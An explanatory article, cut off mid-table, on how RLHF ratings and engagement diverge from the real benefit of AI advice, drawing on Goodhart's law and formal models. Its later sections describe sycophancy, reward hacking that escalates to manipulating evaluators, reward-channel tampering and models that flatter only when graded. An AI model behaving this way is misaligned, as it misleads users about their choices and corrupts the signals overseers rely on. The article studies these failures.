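# Divergence between training proxies and real-world impact in AI decision-support systems

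## Decision-support systems and the signals they are trained on

A decision-support system is an AI system whose output, such as a score, recommendation or conversational advice, informs a person's decision. Its value depends on its real impact, which is how its output changes what happens to the user and others compared with what would have happened without it. Real impact is slow and expensive to observe, so developers mostly train on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in its place. Common proxies include ratings, choices between two answers, and time spent using a product. These largely measure perceived usefulness, which is how helpful a user or evaluator judges an output to be, usually before anyone knows its consequences. The proxy and real impact often rise together, but they diverge when a change to the system raises the proxy and real impact does not increase.

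Medicine provides the most formal example. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary of US rules, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) criteria describe software that gives health professionals recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) counts risk scores as decision support if their makers intend them to influence a clinician's judgment. For instance, a hospital system might show a doctor a 30% chance that a patient will develop sepsis, and the doctor then decides whether to start antibiotics.

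A shopping adviser does the same kind of work with less at stake. Someone describes the laptop they need and how much they can spend, the system recommends one, and the person buys it, buys a different one or closes the page.

People bring all kinds of decisions to general assistants. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and cut them to about 639,000 by filtering for unique users. A classifier then identified roughly 38,000 conversations, or about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Careers accounted for 26% of these and relationships for 12%, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?*, which gives whether to take a job offer and whether to leave a relationship as typical questions. Anthropic's count excludes requests for objective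 information, which also inform decisions, so the share of conversations that support some decision is presumably higher.

### From output to outcome

An output has its effect through a belief and a decision. Suppose a nurse asks an assistant whether to leave a large hospital for a small clinic. The assistant recommends the clinic and gives reasons (the output). She comes to believe that the clinic is stable and that the hours will suit her (the belief), and she resigns (the decision). A year later, she may be sleeping better or looking for work (the outcome). No step guarantees the next, since she might doubt the advice, believe it but stay where she is, or follow sound advice and have bad luck. With the sepsis score, the clinician holds the belief and makes the decision, but the patient lives with the outcome.

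Developers can take a reading at any point along this chain, and the common training signals come from different points.

| Signal | Where it comes from | Place in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's comparison | A paid evaluator reads two outputs and picks one | After the output; the evaluator has no decision of their own to make |
| Thumbs-up | A user clicks a button beside the answer | After the output, usually before the decision |
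| Engagement | Logs of clicks, session length and return visits | During use, on either side of the decision |
| Recorded label | Old files, such as a diagnosis in a patient's record | After the outcome of an earlier case, before that of the new one |
| Later result | Follow-up of the person who received the advice | After the outcome |

People usually compare responses or give a thumbs-up before there is any outcome to judge. Engagement can be measured after the outcome, but it records how people use the product, which is ambiguous evidence of whether the advice helped. The nurse may return to the assistant because its last advice worked, or because it didn't and she now needs help finding a job.

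Recorded labels can contain patient outcomes. Developers can train a sepsis score, for example, on thousands of old files that show what happened to each patient. But those outcomes come from earlier patients under the treatment they received, so accurate predictions of sepsis don't show what happens to patients once doctors start seeing the score. The label may also be a human judgment, such as a diagnosis entered by a clinician.

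The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes developers collecting user feedback and tracking performance and impact metrics after a system is released, then updating the system to fix the problems they find. Developers can also train directly on user feedback, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up data in the 2025 update of GPT-4o that it withdrew because the model flattered users.

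### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, which gives it broad knowledge but no particular disposition to help anyone. Post-training turns this base model into an assistant. Much of the work on proxies and impact concerns one post-training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the outputs that people will probably prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate good answers written by people, and continues with collecting comparisons, training a reward model and training the policy.

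The comparisons exist because judging answers is easier than writing them. Few annotators could write an ideal answer to an arbitrary question, and for qualities such as tone there is no single correct answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 participants from 75 countries on the answers of 21 language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The second answer won. Preference and accuracy agree here, partly because anyone can look up who the president is, whereas an annotator comparing two answers to the nurse's question has nothing to look up.

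In the next step developers turn the comparisons into a reward model, a model that predicts how people would rate an output. They typically take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and put in its place a component that produces a single number, the reward r. They then adjust the model until its numbers fit the recorded choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, under which the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

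P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

An answer has a 50% probability of being preferred if the two rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher. Adding a hundred points to every answer's reward would change none of these figures, so the comparisons determine only relative rewards. If both answers to the nurse would leave her worse off, one is still recorded as the better answer, and the data don't show that both were bad. The basic model also assumes that all annotators share the same preferences, but Liu and colleagues point out that they differ in expertise, attention and values.

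Finally, developers train the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. It generates answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely in small steps. If reward were the only aim, the policy could drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and the policy maximises

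average reward − τ × KL divergence from the starting model

where τ is a positive number that the developers choose.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting point. It is the average of ln(p/q) over answers sampled from the trained model, where p is an answer's probability under the trained model and q is its probability under the starting model. Suppose the starting model recommends the clinic to the nurse half the time and the hospital half the time, and training shifts this to 90% and 10%. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. It would also be 0.37 if the model had come to favour the hospital nine times out of ten, because the KL divergence measures the size of the change and not whether it helped anyone.

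Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or selection drives a system towards a high score on the proxy. In the formula above, a smaller τ means higher pressure. The policy that maximises the formula multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/τ), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and one scores one point higher. With τ at 1, the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With τ at 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so the model almost never gives the other answer.

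Developers can also select for high reward-model scores without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the model produces N answers to the same prompt, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N makes a strong answer more likely, but Liu and colleagues warn that it also makes it easier to find an answer that scores well because of an error in the reward model. KL divergence can measure how far both this method and training shift the distribution of answers. For best-of-N, the shift is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.6 for four samples and 3.6 for a hundred.

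Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It is simpler to run, but the signal is still somebody's choice between two texts.

Human approval is now one training signal among several. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a list of written principles and revises it, and developers fine-tune the model on the revisions. An AI grader then replaces the human annotator in choosing the better of two answers. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer and awards, say, one point for a correct result and none for a wrong one. Bengio and colleagues name this and RLHF as the two prominent forms of reinforcement learning in post-training.

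It is less clear how much this helps with advice. Verifiable rewards work only where something can check the output, and Liu and colleagues add that even then they usually capture a narrow notion of quality. No program can check whether the nurse should take the job. AI graders and written principles can be applied to such questions, and the principles may well correct some of annotators' mistakes. But an AI grader, like an annotator, judges the answer before the user has made the decision or seen its outcome.

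### The origin of Goodhart's law

The worry about proxies is older than machine learning and comes from monetary policy. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped to estimate how much money the British public would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending and steering by interest rates, which it began to do in 1971. Within a couple of years the equation for the broad measure of money had broken down, as Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?*. Critics blamed loose policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the new regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits with better rates. He also noticed that such equations were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that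 the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In what he calls a jocular footnote, written for a conference in Australia in 1975, he proposed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", as quoted by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales may well predict births, but if a government restricted them to slow population growth, people would marry and have children without rings.

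The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar law by studying social programmes, arguably before Goodhart. He held that the more officials rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a teaching experiment in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, which led the contractors to teach the answers. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 critique of audit in British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is stronger than Goodhart's footnote, which described only a tendency. Manheim and Garrabrant, who distinguish several ways in which a metric can fail, treat the problem as a matter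 of degree. They argue that a metric that can improve a system stops helping, or starts to do harm, when people optimise for it strongly enough.

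## The difference between seeming useful and being useful

Perceived usefulness is a judgment made by a particular person at a particular time. An annotator might give the recommendation to join the small clinic four stars out of five. The nurse might give it five stars on the evening she reads it and one star a year later. All three ratings are for the same text, but each is made with different knowledge about it.

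Real impact is a comparison. Let V(with) be how well things go for everyone the decision affects if the person receives the advice, and V(without) how well things would have gone otherwise. Then

real impact = V(with) − V(without)

Only one of these ever happens. If the nurse moves to the clinic and is happier a year later, the advice may still have had no impact, because she might have moved anyway.

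Philosophers use the same comparison to define harm. On the counterfactual comparative account, which Hanna sets out in *Harm* (2015), an event harms someone overall if and only if it makes things go worse for them than they otherwise would have gone. Such accounts are dominant, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), although critics have found many cases they seem to get wrong. Suppose a friend would have given the nurse the same bad advice an hour later. The assistant then made no difference, so its real impact is zero, even if it seems natural to say that it harmed her. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a definition that counts some events as harmful when the counterfactual account does not. This definition may be better for assigning blame, but a developer deciding what to train needs to know what difference the advice makes.

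The result depends on what "without the advice" means. The nurse might otherwise have asked nobody, or she might have phoned a former colleague who works at the clinic. If she would have phoned the colleague, even decent advice from an assistant could leave her worse off. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, argues that only some alternatives are relevant to the question a situation raises. For a developer choosing between two versions of an assistant, the relevant alternative to the new version is the old one. V(without) is then the same for both versions and cancels out, so divergence is easier to study than either version's total impact.

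An average can also hide harm. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares what a user received with what they would have received under a default action, and shows that the difference in expected value equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Suppose 50 of 100 nurses would be content with their jobs without advice, and 60 are content after consulting either of two advisers. One adviser helped ten nurses and harmed none, while the other helped 30 and harmed 20. A trial that compares only the totals would show the same result for both.

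### Four sources of a gap

The simplest reason an answer can seem useful without being useful is that the user believes something false. The assistant tells the nurse that the clinic is financially sound, and she rates the answer highly, but the clinic is months from closing. Nothing is wrong with her aims, and she would change her rating at once if she saw the accounts.

People can also approve of something they would reject on reflection, even when they know the facts. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Answering that the other person is probably just busy is comforting and may be reasonable each time, but over several weeks it can delay an honest look at the relationship. A rating of any single answer would not reflect that delay. Behavioural data such as clicks and views have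 a similar weakness. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that they disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions.

In other cases, the harm falls on someone other than the user. Suppose someone asks about a quarrel with their sister, and the assistant takes their side. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani et al., 2026) cites research suggesting that sycophantic answers can make users less willing to repair a relationship and less aware of their own part in the conflict. The user may stay satisfied indefinitely, and the ratings don't include the sister's experience.

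Finally, some effects appear only after the rating. Denton and colleagues use the term "alignment myopia" for training on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences, many of which build up through repeated use. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains accompanied a gradual loss of expertise. A specialist's praise for the software in the first week could have been accurate at the time without reflecting that later loss. Denton and colleagues don't attribute such effects to training alone, and they acknowledge that it is hard to trace long-term outcomes to particular model behaviours when so much else influences people's lives.

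These sources often overlap, but they need different remedies. Showing the nurse the accounts would correct her belief. The person seeking reassurance may need a chance to reflect, and the harm to the sister will appear only if somebody asks her. Hindsight feedback, which collects ratings after the outcome, can reveal late effects and some false beliefs, but it does little about harm that the user never sees or doesn't mind.

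### Hard cases

The assistant tells the nurse that the clinic is losing money. She really wanted the job there and gives the answer one star, but she stays at the hospital and keeps her income when the clinic closes. The answer has low perceived usefulness but high real impact, and training on such ratings would make the assistant give answers like it less often. Accuracy doesn't guarantee a benefit, however. If she had already resigned and could do nothing about it, the same news might only have made her lose sleep.

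Bad advice can turn out well. Suppose an assistant tells someone to put their savings into a single share, which has a 10% chance of gaining them £10,000 and a 90% chance of losing them £5,000. The expected impact is a loss of £3,500. If the share rises, the actual impact is a gain of £10,000 and the user is delighted. Both figures are correct, but the first applies before the outcome is known and the second applies after. *Counterfactual harm* likewise distinguishes the harm expected before an action from the harm it caused, given the outcome. Because a single good result may reflect luck, developers should judge a system by its expected impact, which they can estimate by averaging over many users.

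An AI system's advice can harm users without their noticing. For example, a shopping adviser might recommend a £900 laptop when an equally good one costs £600. The buyer likes the laptop and never learns about the cheaper one. The £300 loss still counts as real impact, because the definition doesn't require anyone to notice it. Asking the buyer again in a year wouldn't reveal the loss, because they would still be happy with the laptop.

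Comfort is part of how a person's life goes, so it counts towards real impact. For example, someone may be waiting for a biopsy result and can do nothing until Thursday. The assistant tells them, truthfully, that most lumps of this kind are harmless, and they sleep better. The answer deserves its high rating, unless the reassurance leads them to skip the appointment. Anderson and colleagues make a related distinction between supporting a person emotionally and endorsing what they believe or plan to do.

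If a nurse reads good advice but ignores it and does what she would have done anyway, the advice has no impact on her decision, even though following it would have helped her. This complicates the use of impact as a target, because a developer can increase the impact of good advice by making it more persuasive, but the same change would make bad advice more harmful.

### Divergence and related failures

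Because divergence concerns the effect of a change to a system, it differs from several failures that can occur alongside it.

A hallucination is a fault in one output, a false statement that a model makes up and presents as fact. If users notice it, ratings and impact may fall together. Hallucinations contribute to divergence between the two when, for example, raters like specific detail and training on their ratings leads a model to invent more of it.

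Anderson and colleagues define sycophancy as unjustified agreement or endorsement. Sycophancy can raise ratings without helping anyone, but ratings can diverge from usefulness without it. For example, an update might produce long answers that look thorough and waste the reader's time without agreeing with anything the user said.

Ordinary prediction error means that a prediction misses its target. A sepsis score will miss some patients however carefully developers train it, and these misses count as divergence only if they get worse, or stop getting better, as the proxy improves. Removing prediction error wouldn't remove divergence. A reward model that predicted every rating perfectly would still score the reassuring answer about the clinic above the true one if people rated the reassuring answer more highly.

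Tampering with the reward channel means changing the signal itself, for instance by editing the file that stores the scores. This raises the recorded reward without changing perceived usefulness. In the four kinds of gap above, by contrast, the ratings are sincere.

### Why more use need not mean more benefit

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model the conflict between what people want in the moment and what they want on reflection. Their paper opens with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. In the model, a platform that wants to benefit its users makes the host's mistake because it can observe only how much they consume.

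The user has an impulsive side (system 1) and a reflective side (system 2), and sees a stream of items such as posts or videos. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
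- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive side, which then moves straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. The reflective side wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the user would like to stop but can't do so until an item fails to attract the impulsive side. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases gives

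expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective side doesn't open the app at all. A higher p therefore lengthens sessions and reduces their benefit, up to the point where the user quits. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the formulas give:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
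|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0, because the user stays away |

Usage triples while the benefit falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises usage always gives the user zero benefit. Sessions can also get longer for a good reason. If p stays at zero and q rises from 0.5 to 5/6, the user again consumes six items, but the benefit is 12. The platform can't distinguish these cases from session length alone.

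Moreishness isn't always bad, since gripping material may also be more valuable. Suppose v equals 3 + p in the same example. The benefit then rises from 4 to about 4.2 as p goes from zero to 0.29, and falls after that. A platform that maximises use would raise p to about 0.85, where sessions average 7.7 items and the benefit is again zero.

Maximising use can also fail to maximise benefit when users don't act on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the content that maximises use is no more moreish than the content that maximises benefit, it must offer less value per item but hold the user's interest for longer. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that takes twelve exchanges to settle a question it could have settled in two has the same fault. But if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar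 value, maximising use gives users nearly the greatest benefit available.

The model shows that such a gap is possible, but field evidence on regret is needed to tell how common it is. The model assumes that the reflective side's wants are the person's real ones. It also assumes that users know on average what a visit is worth and stay away if it would harm them, which is optimistic because people taking advice often don't know this. The nurse can't tell from the conversation whether the assistant is right about the clinic, so her benefit could fall well below zero while she keeps using it.

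### Are users the best judges of their own good?

A serious argument for relying on users' judgment anyway is that people know their own aims, see how things turn out, and can leave a service that fails them. If all three hold, what people approve of and keep using should be a better guide to their good than anyone else's opinion. Some evidence supports this. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalised rankings substantially increased consumer surplus compared with a uniform bestseller list, although the gains were uneven. But consumer surplus is an estimate of benefit based on what people choose, so it largely assumes that they choose well.

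One objection to the claim that people know their aims is that their choices reveal little about those aims. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences don't capture the full meaning of people's values, some of which may have no common scale. When the nurse prefers one answer to another, her choice doesn't show how she weighs sleep against salary, and she may be as conflicted as the guest with the chips. The best reply is that her considered aims are still hers and nobody else knows them better. This seems right, but it supports asking her more carefully, perhaps on another day, and gives little support to relying on a thumbs-up.

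People also probably don't see the results. They see what happened but not what would have happened otherwise, which is why the laptop buyer stays content. Defenders can answer that a developer with only a transcript sees even less, and that people learn from repeated choices and from one another's reviews. Such learning works well for restaurants and reasonably well for laptops, but badly for a resignation or a course of treatment, which a person may face only once.

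In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user quits only once the whole benefit has gone, so someone who keeps using the system may have lost nearly all of it. Users who stay and try to correct the system may have to give up things they enjoy. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who wants calm music while working, on a service that profits from longer listening. If other music keeps them listening longer, they have to choose it less often to steer the algorithm away from it, even when they might enjoy it. Kleinberg and colleagues' model suggests that competition can help to some extent by giving people somewhere better to go. In the example in the table, raising the value of the alternative, W, from 1 to 2 makes the user leave once p passes 0.5 instead of 0.8. But people can compare services in this way only if they can tell how much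 each one helps them.

Even if every premise were true, the argument would apply only to the user's own good, so it would not justify using the user's satisfaction to decide what happens to the sister.

### Paternalism and who decides

Doubting users' judgment can lead to accusations of paternalism. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism by three conditions: one party limits another's liberty or interferes with their decision-making, does so without their consent or without regard for their values, and does it for their own good. Measuring whether advice helped the nurse by her own standards doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does telling her about the clinic's losses and leaving the choice to her. An assistant that hid a good vacancy because it predicted she would regret moving would meet all three.

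Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode that developers train for long-term well-being, with user consent as a central feature. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and could overrule it when it disagreed with them. Anderson and colleagues concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels still steer people.

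How much remaining paternalism is acceptable depends on why paternalism is wrong. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes two liberal objections. One is that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, or at least less good than refusing it. The other is that it violates a right of autonomy whatever its consequences. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds both kinds of argument in John Stuart Mill and holds that the utilitarian one can establish only a presumption against interference. The definition of real impact covers the utilitarian objection. For instance, Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* draws on Mill to argue that making choices develops a person's ability to choose, so an adviser that always picked the right car could still leave its users less able to choose for themselves. The definition doesn't cover a right of autonomy, which limits what a developer may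 do to increase impact, however large the gain.

Somebody also has to decide what V measures, and in practice AI companies decide much of this when they write down how their models should behave. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, distinguish helpfulness from pleasing the user and ask for care for people's deep interests, while treating them as adults who can determine what is good for them. These aims conflict when an adult sincerely wants flattery. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI is warier of letting models act on the company's idea of what is good for society, since it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Its October 2026 revision of the Model Spec nevertheless includes human agency among five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability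 to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is already a modest view about what benefits people.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing, and leaves the question open. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that everyone with a stake should negotiate standards suited to an AI system's social role. This is most promising when people agree on the role's purpose. Patients, doctors and regulators can largely agree that a sepsis score should help people survive. They have no comparable standard for whether the nurse should trade salary for sleep, so her own considered aims are the best measure of what benefits her. But her aims can't settle how much the downsides for her patients or colleagues should count, so those people need a say too.

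## How optimising a proxy breaks its link to the goal

Ratings can be a fair guide to an adviser's usefulness before developers select or train for high ratings. Doing so changes the adviser's answers, and the ratings may be a worse guide to the new answers than to the old ones. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law by what breaks the link between the proxy and the goal.

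### The four variants

The regressional variant comes from ordinary error. A rating depends on how useful an answer is but also on factors such as the annotator's mood, so picking the top-rated answers also favours those rated by annotators in a good mood. The top-rated answers tend to be better than average, but not as good as their ratings indicate. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable because any inexact metric produces it.

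In the extremal variant, optimisation moves the system into a region where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose annotators compared answers of 100 to 400 words, and the longer ones were usually more thorough. A reward model could learn that length is good, and training could then push the adviser towards 3,000-word answers that users don't finish. In this case, the learned rule was only an approximation over a narrow range. In other cases, the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Annotators may judge advice about a CV accurately, for example, but judge advice about pension law mostly by how confident it sounds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional and extremal variants to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal one as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

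The causal variant arises when someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Padding an answer makes it longer but no more informative. Good advice may also make users confident, and confident users may give high ratings, but an adviser can produce the same confidence with an assured tone. A company could also raise its average rating without changing the advice by showing rating buttons only after cheerful conversations.

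Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a milder causal effect, which occurs when someone improves a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. For example, clear writing helps users and pleases annotators. If training makes every answer clear, any remaining differences in ratings must come from something else, so further training on the same ratings may achieve less or do harm.

The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own goals. For example, laptop makers who know that a shopping adviser learns from reviews could flood review sites with praise for their own models. Sometimes the incentive itself creates the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, annotators paid per comparison may save time by always choosing the longer answer.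 The adversarial variant overlaps with the others because an agent can bring about a regressional, extremal or causal failure.

### Is a trained model an adversary?

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a model sometimes flatters and flattery scores well, training will produce more of it, even if nothing in the model represents the annotator. An extreme search for high scores is therefore enough to explain the flattery, without assuming that the model is trying to outwit its developer. The result resembles a cobra effect, because the developer supplies a score and training raises it in an unintended way. But people who breed cobras for a bounty know what the bounty is for and want something else, while a model can learn to flatter without any such knowledge or aim.

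Proxies also fail in biology, where no deliberate gaming is needed. In *Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) propose a common mechanism for such cases in brains, economies and ecosystems, which they call proxy failure. They argue that whenever selection or incentives depend on an imperfect proxy, pressure arises that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal. If peahens choose mates by their tails, selection favours showy tails whether or not the males are healthier. People can respond to the same pressure deliberately, as the test contractors in Texarkana did. John and colleagues add that the failure is often only partial.

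More capable models may be more likely to actively manipulate the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves the term "adversarial" for this behaviour. It judged the models of 2022 too weak for it and warned that its measurements might not hold for stronger ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how models escalate from exaggerating superficial features, such as length, to manipulating the evaluator.

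One way to distinguish extreme search from learned manipulation is to test whether the behaviour depends on the evaluator. A model that flatters everyone in all circumstances is probably the product of search, while one that flatters only when it has evidence that someone will grade the answer is behaving as an adversary would. The remedy depends on the cause, because more varied comparisons can correct a reward model's preference for long answers, but a model that adjusts its behaviour to its grader may learn to satisfy the new comparisons too. For an adviser trained on ratings, extreme search is the better default explanation because it requires fewer assumptions, and claims of learned manipulation need separate evidence.

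### When the error is only noise

A simple model shows how much damage the regressional variant can do by itself. Let U be an answer's real value, E the error in its rating, and P = U + E its proxy score. Suppose U and E are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A high score is then equally due to value and error on average, so the expected real value of an answer with score P is

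E[U | P] = P/2

Best-of-N sampling then gives these averages:

| Answers sampled (N) | Proxy score of the chosen answer | Its real value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The highest-scoring of 100 answers will be worth less than its score of 3.5 suggests. But it is still much better than a typical answer, and the chance that its real value is below average is only about 1%. If the developer could have selected on real value directly, the chosen answer would have been worth 2.5.

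Noisier ratings make selection less useful but not harmful. If the standard deviation of E is three, the expected real value is P/10, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers has a proxy score of about 7.9 and a real value of about 0.8 on average. A developer who knows how noisy the ratings are can also correct the scores, which in the first example means halving them. This is why *Embedded Agency* calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat.

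This kind of noise makes real value lower than the proxy score suggests, but it doesn't cause divergence, since real value keeps rising with the proxy. The result depends on the errors being unrelated to an answer's value and impossible for the adviser to produce. An annotator's mood is a reasonable example of such an error, but a fondness for compliments isn't, because the adviser can supply compliments.

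### When a higher rating costs real value

Suppose every answer has room for ten sentences, of which h are honest and f are flattering. Annotators rate the answer h + 2f, but its real value is h. Replacing an honest sentence with a flattering one therefore raises the rating by one and lowers the real value by one.

| Honest sentences | Flattering sentences | Rating | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
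| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 17 | 3 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

The highest possible rating, 20, goes to an answer that is worth nothing.

This may not be visible in the first batch of ratings. Suppose some early answers have three honest sentences and one flattering one, while others have six and two. The shorter answers get a rating of 5 and have a real value of 3, while the longer ones get a rating of 10 and have a real value of 6, so the rating appears to track real value perfectly. If developers then train on the rating, an adviser that starts with the longer answers can fill its two spare sentences with flattery, which raises the rating to 14 while real value stays at 6. After that, it can raise the rating only by replacing honest sentences with flattering ones.

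The outcome depends on the weight given to flattery. If the rating were h + 0.5f, the best-rated answer would be entirely honest, even though annotators would still give credit for worthless flattery. An imperfect proxy can be safe to maximise if it gets the trade-offs right.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about proxies that omit some of what people value. In its model, the proxy rewards only some of the attributes people value, and limited resources force trade-offs between attributes. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the system could score higher by moving resources from an omitted attribute to a rewarded one. The flattery example is similar but isn't strictly a case of this theorem, since every attribute in the theorem has real value and flattery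 has none. A closer match would be annotators who reward clarity and friendliness but ignore accuracy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender that produces advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose diversity and well-being start at 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1, and developers reward only revenue and engagement quality. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, total value can rise to 20, with all four attributes at 5. It then falls back to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero. The proxy rises throughout, and because total value also rises at first, a developer could easily conclude that the proxy works.

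Their main theorem goes further and gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes people worse off by as much as one likes. It assumes that:

- value increases continuously with every attribute, and so does the use of resources;
- the system optimises the proxy all the way to its limit;
- at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage;
- no attribute can change without limit while the world stays both feasible and acceptable.

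Diminishing returns can satisfy the last condition, for example if each attribute contributes separately to value and adds less with each extra unit of resources. The theorem fits a long series of decisions about someone's savings better than it fits a single ten-sentence answer, which can't become indefinitely bad.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find two ways to avoid the problem. If the system can hold the omitted attributes constant, a proxy that weighs the other attributes correctly is safe. People can also revise the proxy regularly so that it rewards whatever matters most at the time, provided the system wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough for them to react. For an adviser, revising the proxy could mean telling annotators to check facts once accuracy starts to slip, so somebody must already be measuring accuracy.

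### A reward that is partly right

Because of its KL penalty, RLHF usually stops short of always giving the highest-scoring answer. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows what this means for a reward that mixes a true part with a spurious one. Let a be the probability that an answer is acceptable, s a feature that annotators reward although it doesn't make answers better, and w the weight on the true part. The reward is

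r = wa + (1 − w)s

and the trained policy gives each answer with a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(wa/τ) × exp((1 − w)s/τ)

where τ is again the strength of the KL penalty. Lowering it strengthens both exponential factors, so the same pressure that favours acceptable answers also favours spurious ones.

In Gans's example there are three possible answers and w is 0.6:

| Answer | Starting probability | Acceptability (a) | Spurious feature (s) | Reward (r) |
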